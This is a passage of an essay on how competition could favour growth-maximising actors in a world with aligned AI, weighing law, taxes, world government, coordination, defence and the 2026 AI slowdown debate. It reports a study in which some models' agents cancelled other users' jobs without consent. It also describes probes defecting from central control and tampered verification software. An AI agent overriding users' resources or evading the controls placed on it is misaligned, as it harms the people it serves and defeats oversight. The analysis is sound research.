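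Laws that depend on people dying may also stop working. Mowshowitz expects the very rich not to die in a world this advanced. If so, an inheritance tax would collect nothing from them, and a legal period that starts at someone's death would never start. Lawmakers would have to base these laws on a number of years instead.

### Who owns an asteroid

The law is least developed for the resources that would matter most, those in space. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, occupation or any other means. Several countries have since decided that this doesn't cover extracted material. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell the space resources they obtain. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The Artemis Accords, American-led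 principles from 2020 that more than 50 countries have signed, likewise treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. They also provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations, which critics fear could turn into territory.

Together these rules reward speed. If an asteroid holds 1,000 tonnes of useful metal and Bruno can extract 10 tonnes a year, he will own all of it by the time Clara has spent a century deciding whether anyone should mine it. If the law had given each of them title to half in advance, she would still have her 500 tonnes and could take as long as she liked to decide. Secure claims to untouched resources would therefore help a reflective actor more than ownership of extracted ones. They would also remove much of the reason for the wasteful race on Hanson's frontier, where nobody owns a site until they reach it.

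Under the Moon Agreement of 1979, the Moon's resources are the common heritage of mankind, and the parties agree to set up an international regime to share them once mining becomes feasible. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A United Nations working group is drafting non-binding principles for space resources under a plan that runs to 2027. Proposals to divide galaxies equally among everyone alive, which Lermen mocks, at least address the right question at the right time, since agreement is easier before anyone knows who will get there first.

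Satellite orbits are a small-scale precedent for allocating resources in space. Most positions above the equator are first come, first served, and operators lose them if they don't put a satellite there within seven years. But in the 1980s, governments agreed to reserve capacity in certain frequency bands for every country, including those with no satellites. A similar reserve in the asteroid belt would protect latecomers, as long as they didn't sell it cheaply to an expansionist actor in the first year.

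### When the winner also writes the rules

An expansionist will try to change laws that constrain it. If a tax cost a power maximiser $20 billion a year and paid a billion people $20 each, the maximiser would spend up to $20 billion a year to get rid of it, while hardly any of the recipients would spend an afternoon defending it. *Dos Capital* quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to deny that technology billionaires turned their money into political power but says he can no longer deny it of all of them.

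Aligned AI would help the recipients too. Anna's AI could read every bill, notice the clause that costs her $20, and organise a campaign with a million others for a few cents each. But the power maximiser can keep trying. If it has a 5% chance of success each year, it has a 92% chance of winning at least once in 50 years. One defeat needn't matter if voters can restore the tax the following year, but it matters a great deal if the power maximiser has time to buy the courts, build a private army or move the assets out of reach before they do. So for a legal order to outlast such an actor, it has to make those steps hard to take and easy to reverse, even in years when the actor has a friendly government.

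Limits on force are the most important legal checks on displacement. Salib and Goldstein suggest making AIs' legal rights depend on their not using their wealth to become more dangerous to humans, and legislators could apply the same condition to any very large owner. Someone would then have to inspect these owners for compliance. If the AI systems of the police, the courts and the tax office obey whoever heads the agency, an expansionist needs to corrupt only a few people. To prevent this, those systems would have to refuse unlawful orders from the people who run them, which is a more demanding design requirement than doing what a user wants. Elections also need protection from bought votes and from voters created by copying.

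Trammell and Ho discuss a cruder safeguard, in which each citizen owns some valuable machinery and can switch it off or even destroy it. This would restore something like the power to strike, without depending on the goodwill of the rich. They raise it mainly to show how far direct control could go, and they acknowledge immense risks if it were built badly.

Whether these checks work may depend on when they are applied. A power maximiser with 5% of the world's wealth still needs the owners of the other 95% to trade with it, lend to it and enforce its contracts, so they can make it pay a tax. If it grows to 60% and has its own security force, it may stop paying.

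## Coordination, central authority and defence as ways to end selection

A tax holds back a power maximiser only where somebody collects it. Suppose the country where Anna and Bruno live taxes large fortunes heavily and spends the money on clinics, while its neighbours do neither. If this lowers the country's growth by one percentage point a year, after 300 years its economy will be a twentieth as large, relative to its neighbours', as it was at the start. The tax has ended the contest between Anna and Bruno, but their country is now losing to its neighbours much as Anna was losing to Bruno.

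Assadi describes three conditions that could each stop such a process. A world government could ban practices that help actors compete but that hardly anyone wants. Independent states or companies could enforce a similar ban together if they coordinated strongly enough. If defence were much easier than attack, Anna could ignore her competitors, because falling behind wouldn't put her at their mercy. Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these conditions.

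### A lower bound on the risk

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Write $G$ for world government, $C$ for strong coordination and $D$ for strong defensive advantage. Then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } G, \text{no } C).$$

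Assadi doesn't put numbers on these probabilities. For illustration, suppose they are 50%, 60% and 70%. Out of 100 possible futures, 50 have no world government. 30 of those 50 also lack strong coordination, and 21 of those 30 also lack a strong defensive advantage, so the bound is 21%.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% |
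| 10% | 60% | 70% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

To get the bound below 1%, someone has to be about 80% confident in each condition, or nearly certain of one. Assadi argues that few people have grounds for such confidence. The second and third probabilities are also conditional. A world whose states never united may be one where treaties fail too, so the 60% should be an estimate for that world rather than for the world in general.

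The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might exist and still allow the competition to continue. It could also be lower, because humanity might die out first. A 10% chance of extinction would reduce the 21% to about 19%.

The premise of inevitability is open to doubt. Competition might happen to lead to a world people would have chosen, or selection might be too weak to change the world much. Neither outcome is an evolutionary future under the literal definition. In his interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi says he is mainly concerned with whether anyone had the chance to choose, not whether the result was worth choosing. The 21% is easier to defend as the probability that nobody could have steered the outcome.

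### One authority at the top

Bostrom goes further than Assadi and argues that only a *singleton* could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

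The argument is the same as the one about Anna's country. Bostrom says that a local power can shape competition among its own members, but unless its policies happen to maximise output, they will put it at a disadvantage in competition with other powers. Governments that foresaw this might drop their protections long before anyone overtook them. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it would not face this disadvantage.

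Bostrom doesn't think a singleton would have to eliminate every actor that cares only about growth. Robots that owned property and wanted only more of it could still make everyone else richer. The danger comes from actors that reduce what is available to people like Anna, and he would rather tax those actors and subsidise her way of life than ban them outright.

Bostrom argues that the survival of Anna's way of life is a public good, so the people who value it may not pay for it themselves. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to be sure that clinics like hers still exist in a thousand years, and a fund of $50 million would achieve this. If each gave $50, they would all be better off. But one person's $50 is only a millionth of the fund, so each does better by keeping it and hoping the others give.

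A singleton could form by consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency already helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it catches trying to build weapons, but it can't use force. Assadi says that if bodies like this could enforce their decisions directly, they would have become a world government. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, and thinks another catastrophe might push states further towards a world government. A singleton could also arise from something nobody expects. Assadi observes that someone in the year 600 asking which state would unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared Persia with Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

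Conquest is the other obvious route. A country might outgrow all others or gain a decisive weapon, such as a nuclear missile defence that no rival has.

One of Bostrom's examples is a moral code that spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose obeying the code costs an actor 1% of its income, while the better treatment adds 3% if all its trading partners obey and proportionally less if fewer do. Obeying then raises the actor's income once more than a third of its partners obey. At that point even a power maximiser would obey, because it would grow faster by doing so, but it would stop once it was large enough to do without partners.

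Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and international organisations. Assadi sees the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the world. Even a world state that lasted a million years before breaking up would have existed for only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

### Whether AI could keep the founders' aims

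AI might make such a government last much longer. Assadi suggests that AI systems could make the important decisions and enforce the laws, and that if their goals never changed, the civilisation's values might not change either. He would count this as humanity choosing its future, provided that some group of people had chosen those goals.

Enforcement is hardest in space, where a central authority could learn of a rebellion thousands of years after it began. Bostrom proposes giving every colonising probe a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to build only successors that share this desire. Checks on new probes would get stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

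Whether probes stay loyal depends on how fast their chance of defecting falls from one generation to the next. If each generation has a constant one-in-a-million chance of defecting, a line of descent has only a 37% chance of staying loyal for a million generations. If better checks halve the chance every generation, the total risk for that line never exceeds two in a million. But if the number of probes also doubles every generation, the expected number of defectors stays the same each time. The chance of defection therefore has to fall faster than the number of probes grows, because a single expansionist line that escaped could become the fastest grower in its region. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone settling space until it had the technology to control the process.

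Intent alignment alone doesn't provide this stability, because an AI that does whatever its present rulers want will change course when they do. An AI that instead holds to the founders' aims must sometimes refuse the people in charge, and it will preserve any mistakes the founders made.

### Agreements between equals

Cooperation doesn't always need a government. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's example of the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots far enough apart not to interfere with one another. They drew lots for a starting spot, and each boat moved along by one every day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. States have managed something similar at least once, when they agreed to limit the chemicals that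 were destroying the ozone layer.

Agreements between rational rivals fail for two main reasons, which Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon. One is that private information can make rivals disagree about their odds of winning. If they agreed on the odds, they could find a split that both prefer to fighting, because war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute territory worth $100 billion, and a war would cost each of them $10 billion. If one privately puts its chances of winning at 70%, and the other puts its own at 60%, the first will demand at least $60 billion and the second at least $50 billion. Together they demand more than the territory is worth, so they fight.

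States can't always fix this by sharing what they know. If the United States proved in detail that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, it might also show an enemy how to destroy them. Cryptography might help. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and Assadi thinks future versions might let states disclose only what they need to for a negotiation. A leader's resolve is harder to prove, at least without reliable lie detectors.

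The other reason is that states can break their promises. If the two states agree that the stronger one should take 60% of the territory, that state becomes even stronger and can demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. One remedy is a deposit that a state loses if it is caught cheating. If cheating would gain it $5 billion and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit has to exceed $10 billion. Somebody also has to hold the money where the cheating state can't seize it.

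Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement between them. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard tampering can be to detect. Contestants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads that had to look sound to expert readers but give false results in use. The winning program altered the number of bytes it analysed, so a state could have passed off objects with very little fissile material as real warheads and claimed credit for dismantling them.

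Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because a neural network's inner workings may be nearly as opaque to the network itself as our brains are to us. Intent alignment doesn't guarantee such cooperation either, since an AI negotiating for Anna would be honest with her but would deceive Bruno if she wanted it to.

### An actor with nothing to gain

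Better verification would do much less about a power maximiser, whose objection to slowing down has nothing to do with mistrust.

The others might try to pay an actor that wants only growth to accept a limit on its growth. Suppose it has $1 trillion growing at 5% a year, and they want it to grow at 4%. The limit would cost it $10 billion in the first year, so it will refuse any smaller payment. If they pay $10 billion, it invests the money and still grows at 5%. Any payment it would accept therefore defeats the purpose of the deal.

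Assadi considers whether preferences might converge as people get richer or learn more. Wealthy people usually gain less satisfaction from each extra dollar, so they have less reason to risk a fight, and learning more could settle political disputes that are about facts. Neither effect applies to a power maximiser, which always wants more power and may agree with Clara about every fact. Convergence could still make such actors rarer by leading fewer people to become or create them.

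The remaining option is to stop certain values from gaining power. Carlsmith says this might involve forbidding people to create agents that want only growth, or limiting reproduction, technical progress, space settlement and the build-up of military power. He finds this frightening, and compares it to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

Inspections would also stop harmless newcomers. Suppose one in every thousand new companies is a power maximiser, and inspectors have a test that catches 99% of these and wrongly accuses 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 new companies, they would stop 99 power maximisers and 999 harmless companies. A test that good may not exist, since Clara's accounts look like a power maximiser's until she starts to spend. Inspectors could learn more by reading the instructions she has given her AI, but a government that can read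 everybody's private plans can also find its critics. Established firms would benefit from a strict test whether or not the newcomers it stopped were dangerous.

A singleton might itself become a tyranny, and the lack of rivals that lets it end selection also removes the usual ways of getting rid of bad rulers. When a country adopts ruinous policies today, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and the rest can see that others live better. Bostrom notes that none of this would happen under a bad singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable.

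Carlsmith doubts that such control would work for long, even if good people exercised it. It takes great foresight, and selection happens at many levels, including inside the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. People can also come to value a means for its own sake. A manager Clara hires to build up a fund for clinics may, after 30 years, care mostly about the size of the fund. Carlsmith still expects the best futures to need a good deal of constraint, at least on power maximisers.

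Bostrom answers the fear of uniformity by arguing that a singleton could limit itself to a very small role. It might guarantee security, leave most of life alone, and deliberately preserve different kinds of society. It could also regulate conduct instead of motives, for example by limiting how large any fortune may grow. Enforcing that limit would not require knowing what Clara wanted, but it would restrict her as much as her rival. Assadi thinks that promoting coordination between states may be safer than promoting a world government.

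### Loyal agents with a shared budget

Most of the evidence on cooperation concerns people, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested AI agents that serve different users and draw on the same limited resource. It compared a single agent working for all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent, using five models and 77 scenarios. The scenarios covered four settings: 4 to 16 researchers sharing an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers competing to get their changes into a software release before a deadline, a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients, and group orders and bookings.

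The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send one another messages.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one shared agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one shared agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
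| Clinic, urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the shared agent met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

Greed explains little of this. In the computing task, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. In the group bookings, agents often committed to an order before a relevant message had reached them. But agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it.

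Several remedies worked, and some needed no central agent. In the computing task, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single shared agent once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. In the software task, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they all knew the order of priority. At the clinic, giving every agent stricter instructions raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran group bookings that had failed, 73% of Opus 5's runs succeeded if they blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% if they changed nothing.

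The study is therefore good evidence that giving everyone a loyal agent doesn't make a group cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that loyalty prevents cooperation, because the agents were often bad at working together and some invented facts about other people. The scores also measure the group's total, which a shared agent can raise by dropping somebody's job, and that person might prefer an agent of their own. Nobody's resources grew from one run to the next, so the experiment couldn't show which kind of user would gain a larger share.

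Agents can get in one another's way even when their interests don't conflict. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, they crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so one that reasoned differently from its copies could have done better without any agreement between them. In a mixed group of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, so handing the choice to the same AI that others used led to a longer journey, on average, than making it oneself.

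### Holding out behind a defence

A strong defence requires no agreement and no judgement about anyone's values. Assadi gives the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a precedent. The people there could keep foraging while farmers took over the major continents, until ships could reach the islands. Groups with uncompetitive values might likewise persist in future if they could first secure a safe enough place. Whether space would offer such safety depends on unsettled physics.

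A defender's advantage has to last as well as be large. Suppose Anna can hold her land by spending a hundredth of what an attacker spends. If she and Bruno start equally rich, each devotes the same fraction of their wealth to the contest, and his wealth grows one percentage point faster per year, he can overwhelm her after about 460 years. She needs growth to stop before then, or defence to keep getting cheaper relative to attack. The islanders eventually lost their protection because shipbuilding improved elsewhere.

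Defence also protects whatever people already hold, so it would keep everyone else out of a tyrant's territory just as it would keep Bruno out of Anna's clinics. It doesn't divide up unclaimed resources, so a power maximiser could still take most of those before the borders settled.

### The 2026 debate about slowing down

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies and the US government have been arguing about a small version of this problem. Many people building the most advanced systems say they would like to slow down, but they worry about what competitors would do.

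Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures within days, according to Willison (2026), and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

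In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, the contest is negative-sum and the tools in the letter could end it. Above all, a company that would slow down if it were sure that others were doing so needs verification. The letter contains no solution yet for a company or country that would race even with perfect information, although tools for monitoring computing might eventually help others to stop it.

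*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards. In September, Amodei urged companies to slow the pace, and White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him while policymakers remained divided. A company that declines to join a voluntary slowdown gains ground on those that slow down.

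The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, is also voluntary. Six companies agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Auditors could make a later agreement easier to verify. But neither measure limits how fast companies move, and companies that didn't sign have made no commitments under the accord.

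In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His is the only one of these proposals that would compel an unwilling company, provided that American law applies to that company.

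It would not compel a foreign rival. If the rival were 93 days behind, like the best open-weight model, a 90-day wait would shrink the lead to three days, and a second wait would put the rival in front. The leader would probably lose less than this, because it could continue work that didn't use the new model, and a rival that progresses mainly by copying the leader can't easily overtake it. Still, the leader would lose time with every new model unless the rival faced a similar delay. In an earlier essay, Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could enforce a deal on them.

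*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. This is a commercial version of the worry about harmless newcomers. If testing and assessments cost $50 million a year, a company that earns $10 billion loses half a per cent of its revenue, while one that earns $50 million loses all of it. The waiting period, by contrast, mainly burdens whoever has the strongest model. Whether the plan would protect the leaders therefore depends largely on how large a developer must be for the rules to apply.

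Much of the case for slowing down in 2026 rests on the fear of losing control of AI, and most of that fear would disappear if every AI were intent-aligned. People like Clara would still want time to think and to agree on rules, but they would find it harder to persuade a rival who had nothing to fear from his own systems. Verification would be enough to slow a rival who was racing only because he expected others to race. If he wanted to win for its own sake, they would have to withhold something he needed, such as chips, while he still couldn't make it himself.

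## What a world shaped by this selection would be worth

Stopping a rival who wants growth for its own sake may take inspections, bans or a world government, and any of these could go badly wrong. Whether they are worth the risk depends on how much would be lost if the rival won.

Victory alone doesn't show that the winner is better. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that wouldn't make the result good. A more serious argument for letting competition run is that it produced us, along with most of what we value. In *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith answers with a story in which small fish give rise to bigger fish, which eat them. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process got as far as middle-sized fish and still want it to stop there.

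The record of progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose life dies out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before intelligent beings evolve. Every intelligent being would then live on one of the remaining planets and look back on a long history of success. Bostrom concludes that our history would look much the same whether such success was normal or a fluke.

### What competition might strip away

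A firm under pressure might cut its staff's holidays to whatever keeps them most productive. If it could build workers who never needed rest, it would cut holidays altogether. Carlsmith worries that consciousness, joy, beauty and care for the weak could likewise survive only where they help someone to win.

Conscious minds could be outcompeted even if their disadvantage were small. Suppose minds that feel nothing multiply 0.1% a year faster than conscious minds that are otherwise alike. If the unfeeling minds start as one in a million, they make up half the population after about 14,000 years, far less time than it would take to settle a galaxy. The outcome therefore depends on whether anybody could build a mind that had the intelligence without the feeling, and it is little comfort that the two go together in the animals we know.

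Bostrom doubts that conscious experience will always be useful. He imagines an "uninhabited society", a rich and technologically advanced world in which no one has any welfare. Large companies are a partial precedent. They are complex and powerful, but most people assume that a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff, and would close one without remorse if it benefited no one. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, adds that pleasure and pain may just be how animals happen to be motivated. An artificial worker might do better with explicitly stated goals and nothing resembling either feeling.

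If digital workers have feelings, their owners could probably adjust them, and competition would favour whatever mood got the most work done. Nobody knows which mood that is. People today rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly because it made our ancestors popular, and an employer of digital minds might not care about popularity. The workers' lives could be wonderful if joyful eagerness turned out to be most productive, but there could be trillions of miserable minds if an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes worked better.

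Intent alignment changes who makes this choice, but the same tradeoff remains. Clara can tell her AI to use only happy workers, but if they are less productive, her fortune grows more slowly. Her own happiness is much safer, as is Bruno's, because a rich owner's leisure uses a negligible part of their fortune. If Bruno won everything, the world would contain at least one person who might be enjoying it, whereas a trust that an AI ran purely for growth might contain nobody.

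### What might survive

Carlsmith suspects that comparing power maximisers to cancer or locusts undersells the world they would create. Cancer dies with the host it kills, and locusts don't plan ahead. An actor taking over galaxies would need excellent spaceships, deep scientific knowledge and the ability to solve new problems, so even very strong selection would preserve intelligence and learning. By themselves, these may not be worth much. Carlsmith imagines looking at a universe of extremely detailed machines and finding it only slightly better than a universe of paper clips. He would look for comfort in the minds that ran the machines, if those minds were conscious.

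The winners might be conscious. Perhaps any mind that can model the world, itself and its own thoughts is conscious to some degree, in which case selection could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities needed to win. But if consciousness is just one way of building those abilities, a slightly more efficient unconscious design would replace it. Even if the first view is right, specialised parts that don't need to model themselves might do most of the work, leaving few conscious minds for the amount of computing. Carlsmith regards the question as open, and no experiment has settled it.

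He is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty. Pleasure might come automatically with getting what one wants, in which case successful power maximisers would have plenty. Bostrom's machine with explicit goals would be a counterexample, if anyone could build it. Evolution made gazelles graceful by making them fast, but Carlsmith observes that missiles, which have also been through fairly intense competition, aren't very beautiful.

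Knowing what is good might not help either. Suppose that some moral claims are true, and that every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers them and feels some pull to act on them. If acting on them puts a mind at any competitive disadvantage, selection will favour minds that feel the pull less. Carlsmith compares this to a branch of mathematics in which being wrong made people more powerful. Competition would produce minds that were superb at mathematics in general but wrong about that branch. The winner might still reflect once it had no rivals left, unless selection had already destroyed its interest in doing so.

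Variety has better prospects, because competition can create it. There may be no single best competitor, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, adds that a creature with limited energy can't be the best at everything, and that each new species creates opportunities for others. But this is variety in how actors compete, so a galaxy could contain ten thousand kinds of mining machine that all work for growth and feel nothing.

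### Whether competition would produce kindness again

Millidge makes the most developed case that competing AIs could end up with values people would recognise. On this account, human values evolved under harsh competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Affection keeps allies together, anger leads them to punish cheats, and play and curiosity help them explore. Many other animals have similar drives, and human cultures have refined theirs into ideas they can teach to children, such as honour and justice. A society of AIs facing the same problems might arrive at similar solutions.

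This depends on several conditions:

| Condition | Why it matters | How advanced AI could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one member | One actor outgrows all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Cooperation is worth having | Actors with a single goal have less to exchange |
| Cheating is possible but punishable | Many values exist to prevent it | Perfect monitoring makes those values unnecessary |
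| Memory and communication | Reputations form and allies can coordinate | AI would probably strengthen these |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow rules such as "don't steal" | Agents calculate each time whether stealing pays |

Intent alignment does nothing to secure the last condition, since Bruno's AI may keep his promises only while honesty benefits him. One commenter on Millidge's talk argued that such cooperation isn't friendship, because real friends care about each other for their own sake, while these partners would turn on each other as soon as they stood to gain. The commenter expected habits of cooperation to be just as fragile if people adopted them only because they worked, much as teenagers stop asking their parents for lifts once they can drive.

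The argument depends most on actors having equal power. Millidge notes that being stronger than any one rival is very different from being stronger than all of them combined. If Bruno has 20% of all resources and twenty rivals have 4% each, he is five times as strong as any of them but only a quarter as strong as all of them together, so he still needs allies. He would no longer need them if he had 60%. Another commenter pointed out that human kindness developed among people of similar power, and that humanity's treatment of other species is a discouraging sign of how the strong treat the weak. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and cooperation among humans has made this easier.

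Millidge had already conceded part of this. Replying to a comment that no natural force reliably produces goodness, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce it and that cooperation among AIs needn't include humans, but said that competition can produce goodness and did in human evolution. This claim is much weaker than the talk might suggest, and it fits the evidence better. Where one actor pulls far ahead of all the rest, Millidge's argument gives little reason to expect that actor to treat the others kindly.

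### Accepting competition, and doubting that its end would help

Hanson is far more comfortable with the prospect. He argues that competition has shaped life on Earth for about four billion years, and that the animals and people it produced have on average had lives worth living. He expects values to keep changing until our descendants want reproduction directly and no longer need to change in order to compete. He doesn't find this terrible, because if people stopped talking aloud and lost interest in music, for example, they might enjoy some other art instead. He thinks those who want to preserve "human values" should say which ones, since few would insist on keeping today's taste in clothes.

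His example is mild because somebody is still there to enjoy the other art. History provides little evidence about the harsher case, where nobody is, because conscious engineers have never competed with equally good unconscious ones. Hanson's stronger point is that a world government or an all-powerful AI could also end everything people value, so the fair comparison is between competition and what attempts to control it would really produce.

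In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) compares futures with and without Darwinian competition by how much suffering they would contain. He holds this competition responsible for all the suffering in the world so far, but thinks ending it probably wouldn't end suffering. People who had escaped competition might run simulations of wild nature, with all its pain, or use software that learned from something like pain. He is still somewhat more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, because there would be fewer damaging conflicts and less pressure to learn as fast as possible.

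Tomasik expects that if competition continues, the powerful will keep trading favours with one another, but he is unsure whether compassion for the powerless would last. He accepts Christiano's argument that far-sighted altruists can compete by gathering resources first. But he doubts that they would win, because companies and armies also plan strategically, and an egoist who expected to live for a billion years would care about the distant future as much as any altruist. He guesses that altruists would remain a minority among the powerful, roughly as they are today.

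### How the verdict depends on one's ethics

Suppose the reachable universe contains 100 units of resources, and people like Clara would turn each unit they control into one unit of welfare. The table shows total welfare under three guesses about what power maximisers would do with the rest.

| Share held by people like Clara | Maximisers' part contains nobody | Maximisers' part is half as good | Maximisers' part is as bad as Clara's is good |
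|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 50.5 | −98 |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | −100 |

Suppose a world government would have a 60% chance of securing the whole universe for people like Clara and a 40% chance of becoming a tyranny that produced no welfare. Its expected value would be 60% of the value of Clara's universe. For someone who counts total welfare, that is far better than letting the maximisers win everything if their world would be empty, but only slightly better if their world would be half as good as Clara's. If the tyranny would also be full of misery, letting the maximisers win could easily be better in the second case.

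Someone who cares mainly about suffering would rank the outcomes very differently. The empty universe contains no suffering, so it might be better than Clara's, where even a mostly happy population would include some people in pain. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* estimates a roughly 70% chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. That figure is one person's judgement and does not count happiness. Anyone who shares this outlook has much more reason to care whether the winner's workers can suffer than whether Clara beats the power maximiser.

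People who prize variety might welcome a changing ecosystem of competitors and dread a single government that froze everything. People who prize autonomy have reason to object to an evolutionary future, even a pleasant one, because hardly anyone chose it, but they also have reason to object to telling others what they may want. Carlsmith feels this tension. He regrets having called power maximisers "locusts", since real actors will value growth to different degrees and using the word treats them as enemies in advance. He also wants human values to keep changing, in ways that might make people today uncomfortable. Someone who cares only that whoever exists gets what they want would not object to the maximisers winning, since the survivors would be getting what they want.

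### Losing everything and keeping a share

In the scenarios so far, the maximisers have mostly won outright. They might instead end up with 90% of the universe while people like Anna and Clara permanently keep 10%. Someone who counts total welfare and expects the maximisers' share to contain none would consider this only a tenth as good as people like Anna and Clara having everything. She would also give up a guaranteed half of the universe for a 60% chance of all of it.

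Most people's wishes, by contrast, can be met with limited resources. Anna wants her patients to be well, her family to be safe, and perhaps her community to last. A tenth of the universe would supply this many times over, and the other nine tenths would add little. So little of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth that a maximiser that left the planet and its sunlight alone would give up almost nothing, while Anna would keep nearly everything she cares about. The difference between a small fixed share and none is therefore enormous for her, though it hardly shows in the table.

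A share that keeps shrinking is less secure. Property rights alone wouldn't keep shares fixed, because faster actors would reach most of the unclaimed resources first. People would have to divide those resources in advance. Carlsmith discusses a grand bargain of this kind, in which everyone gets a slice of the future, and he would like it to include even power maximisers where possible. He doesn't assume that anyone will be able to make commitments that last through future technological change.

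A large enough share would also let Clara influence what happened in the rest. Suppose a maximiser produces 60% of world output and she produces 40%, and giving its workers painless lives would lower its output by 1%. She could make up the loss with 1.5% of her output. Unlike a payment to grow more slowly, this would not defeat its own purpose, because she wants the workers to stop suffering and doesn't mind if the maximiser grows as fast as before. If she produced only 1% of world output and the maximiser the other 99%, the same deal would take 99% of her output. In either case she would need to check on the workers and make sure that the maximiser hadn't made them miserable so that she would pay it to stop.
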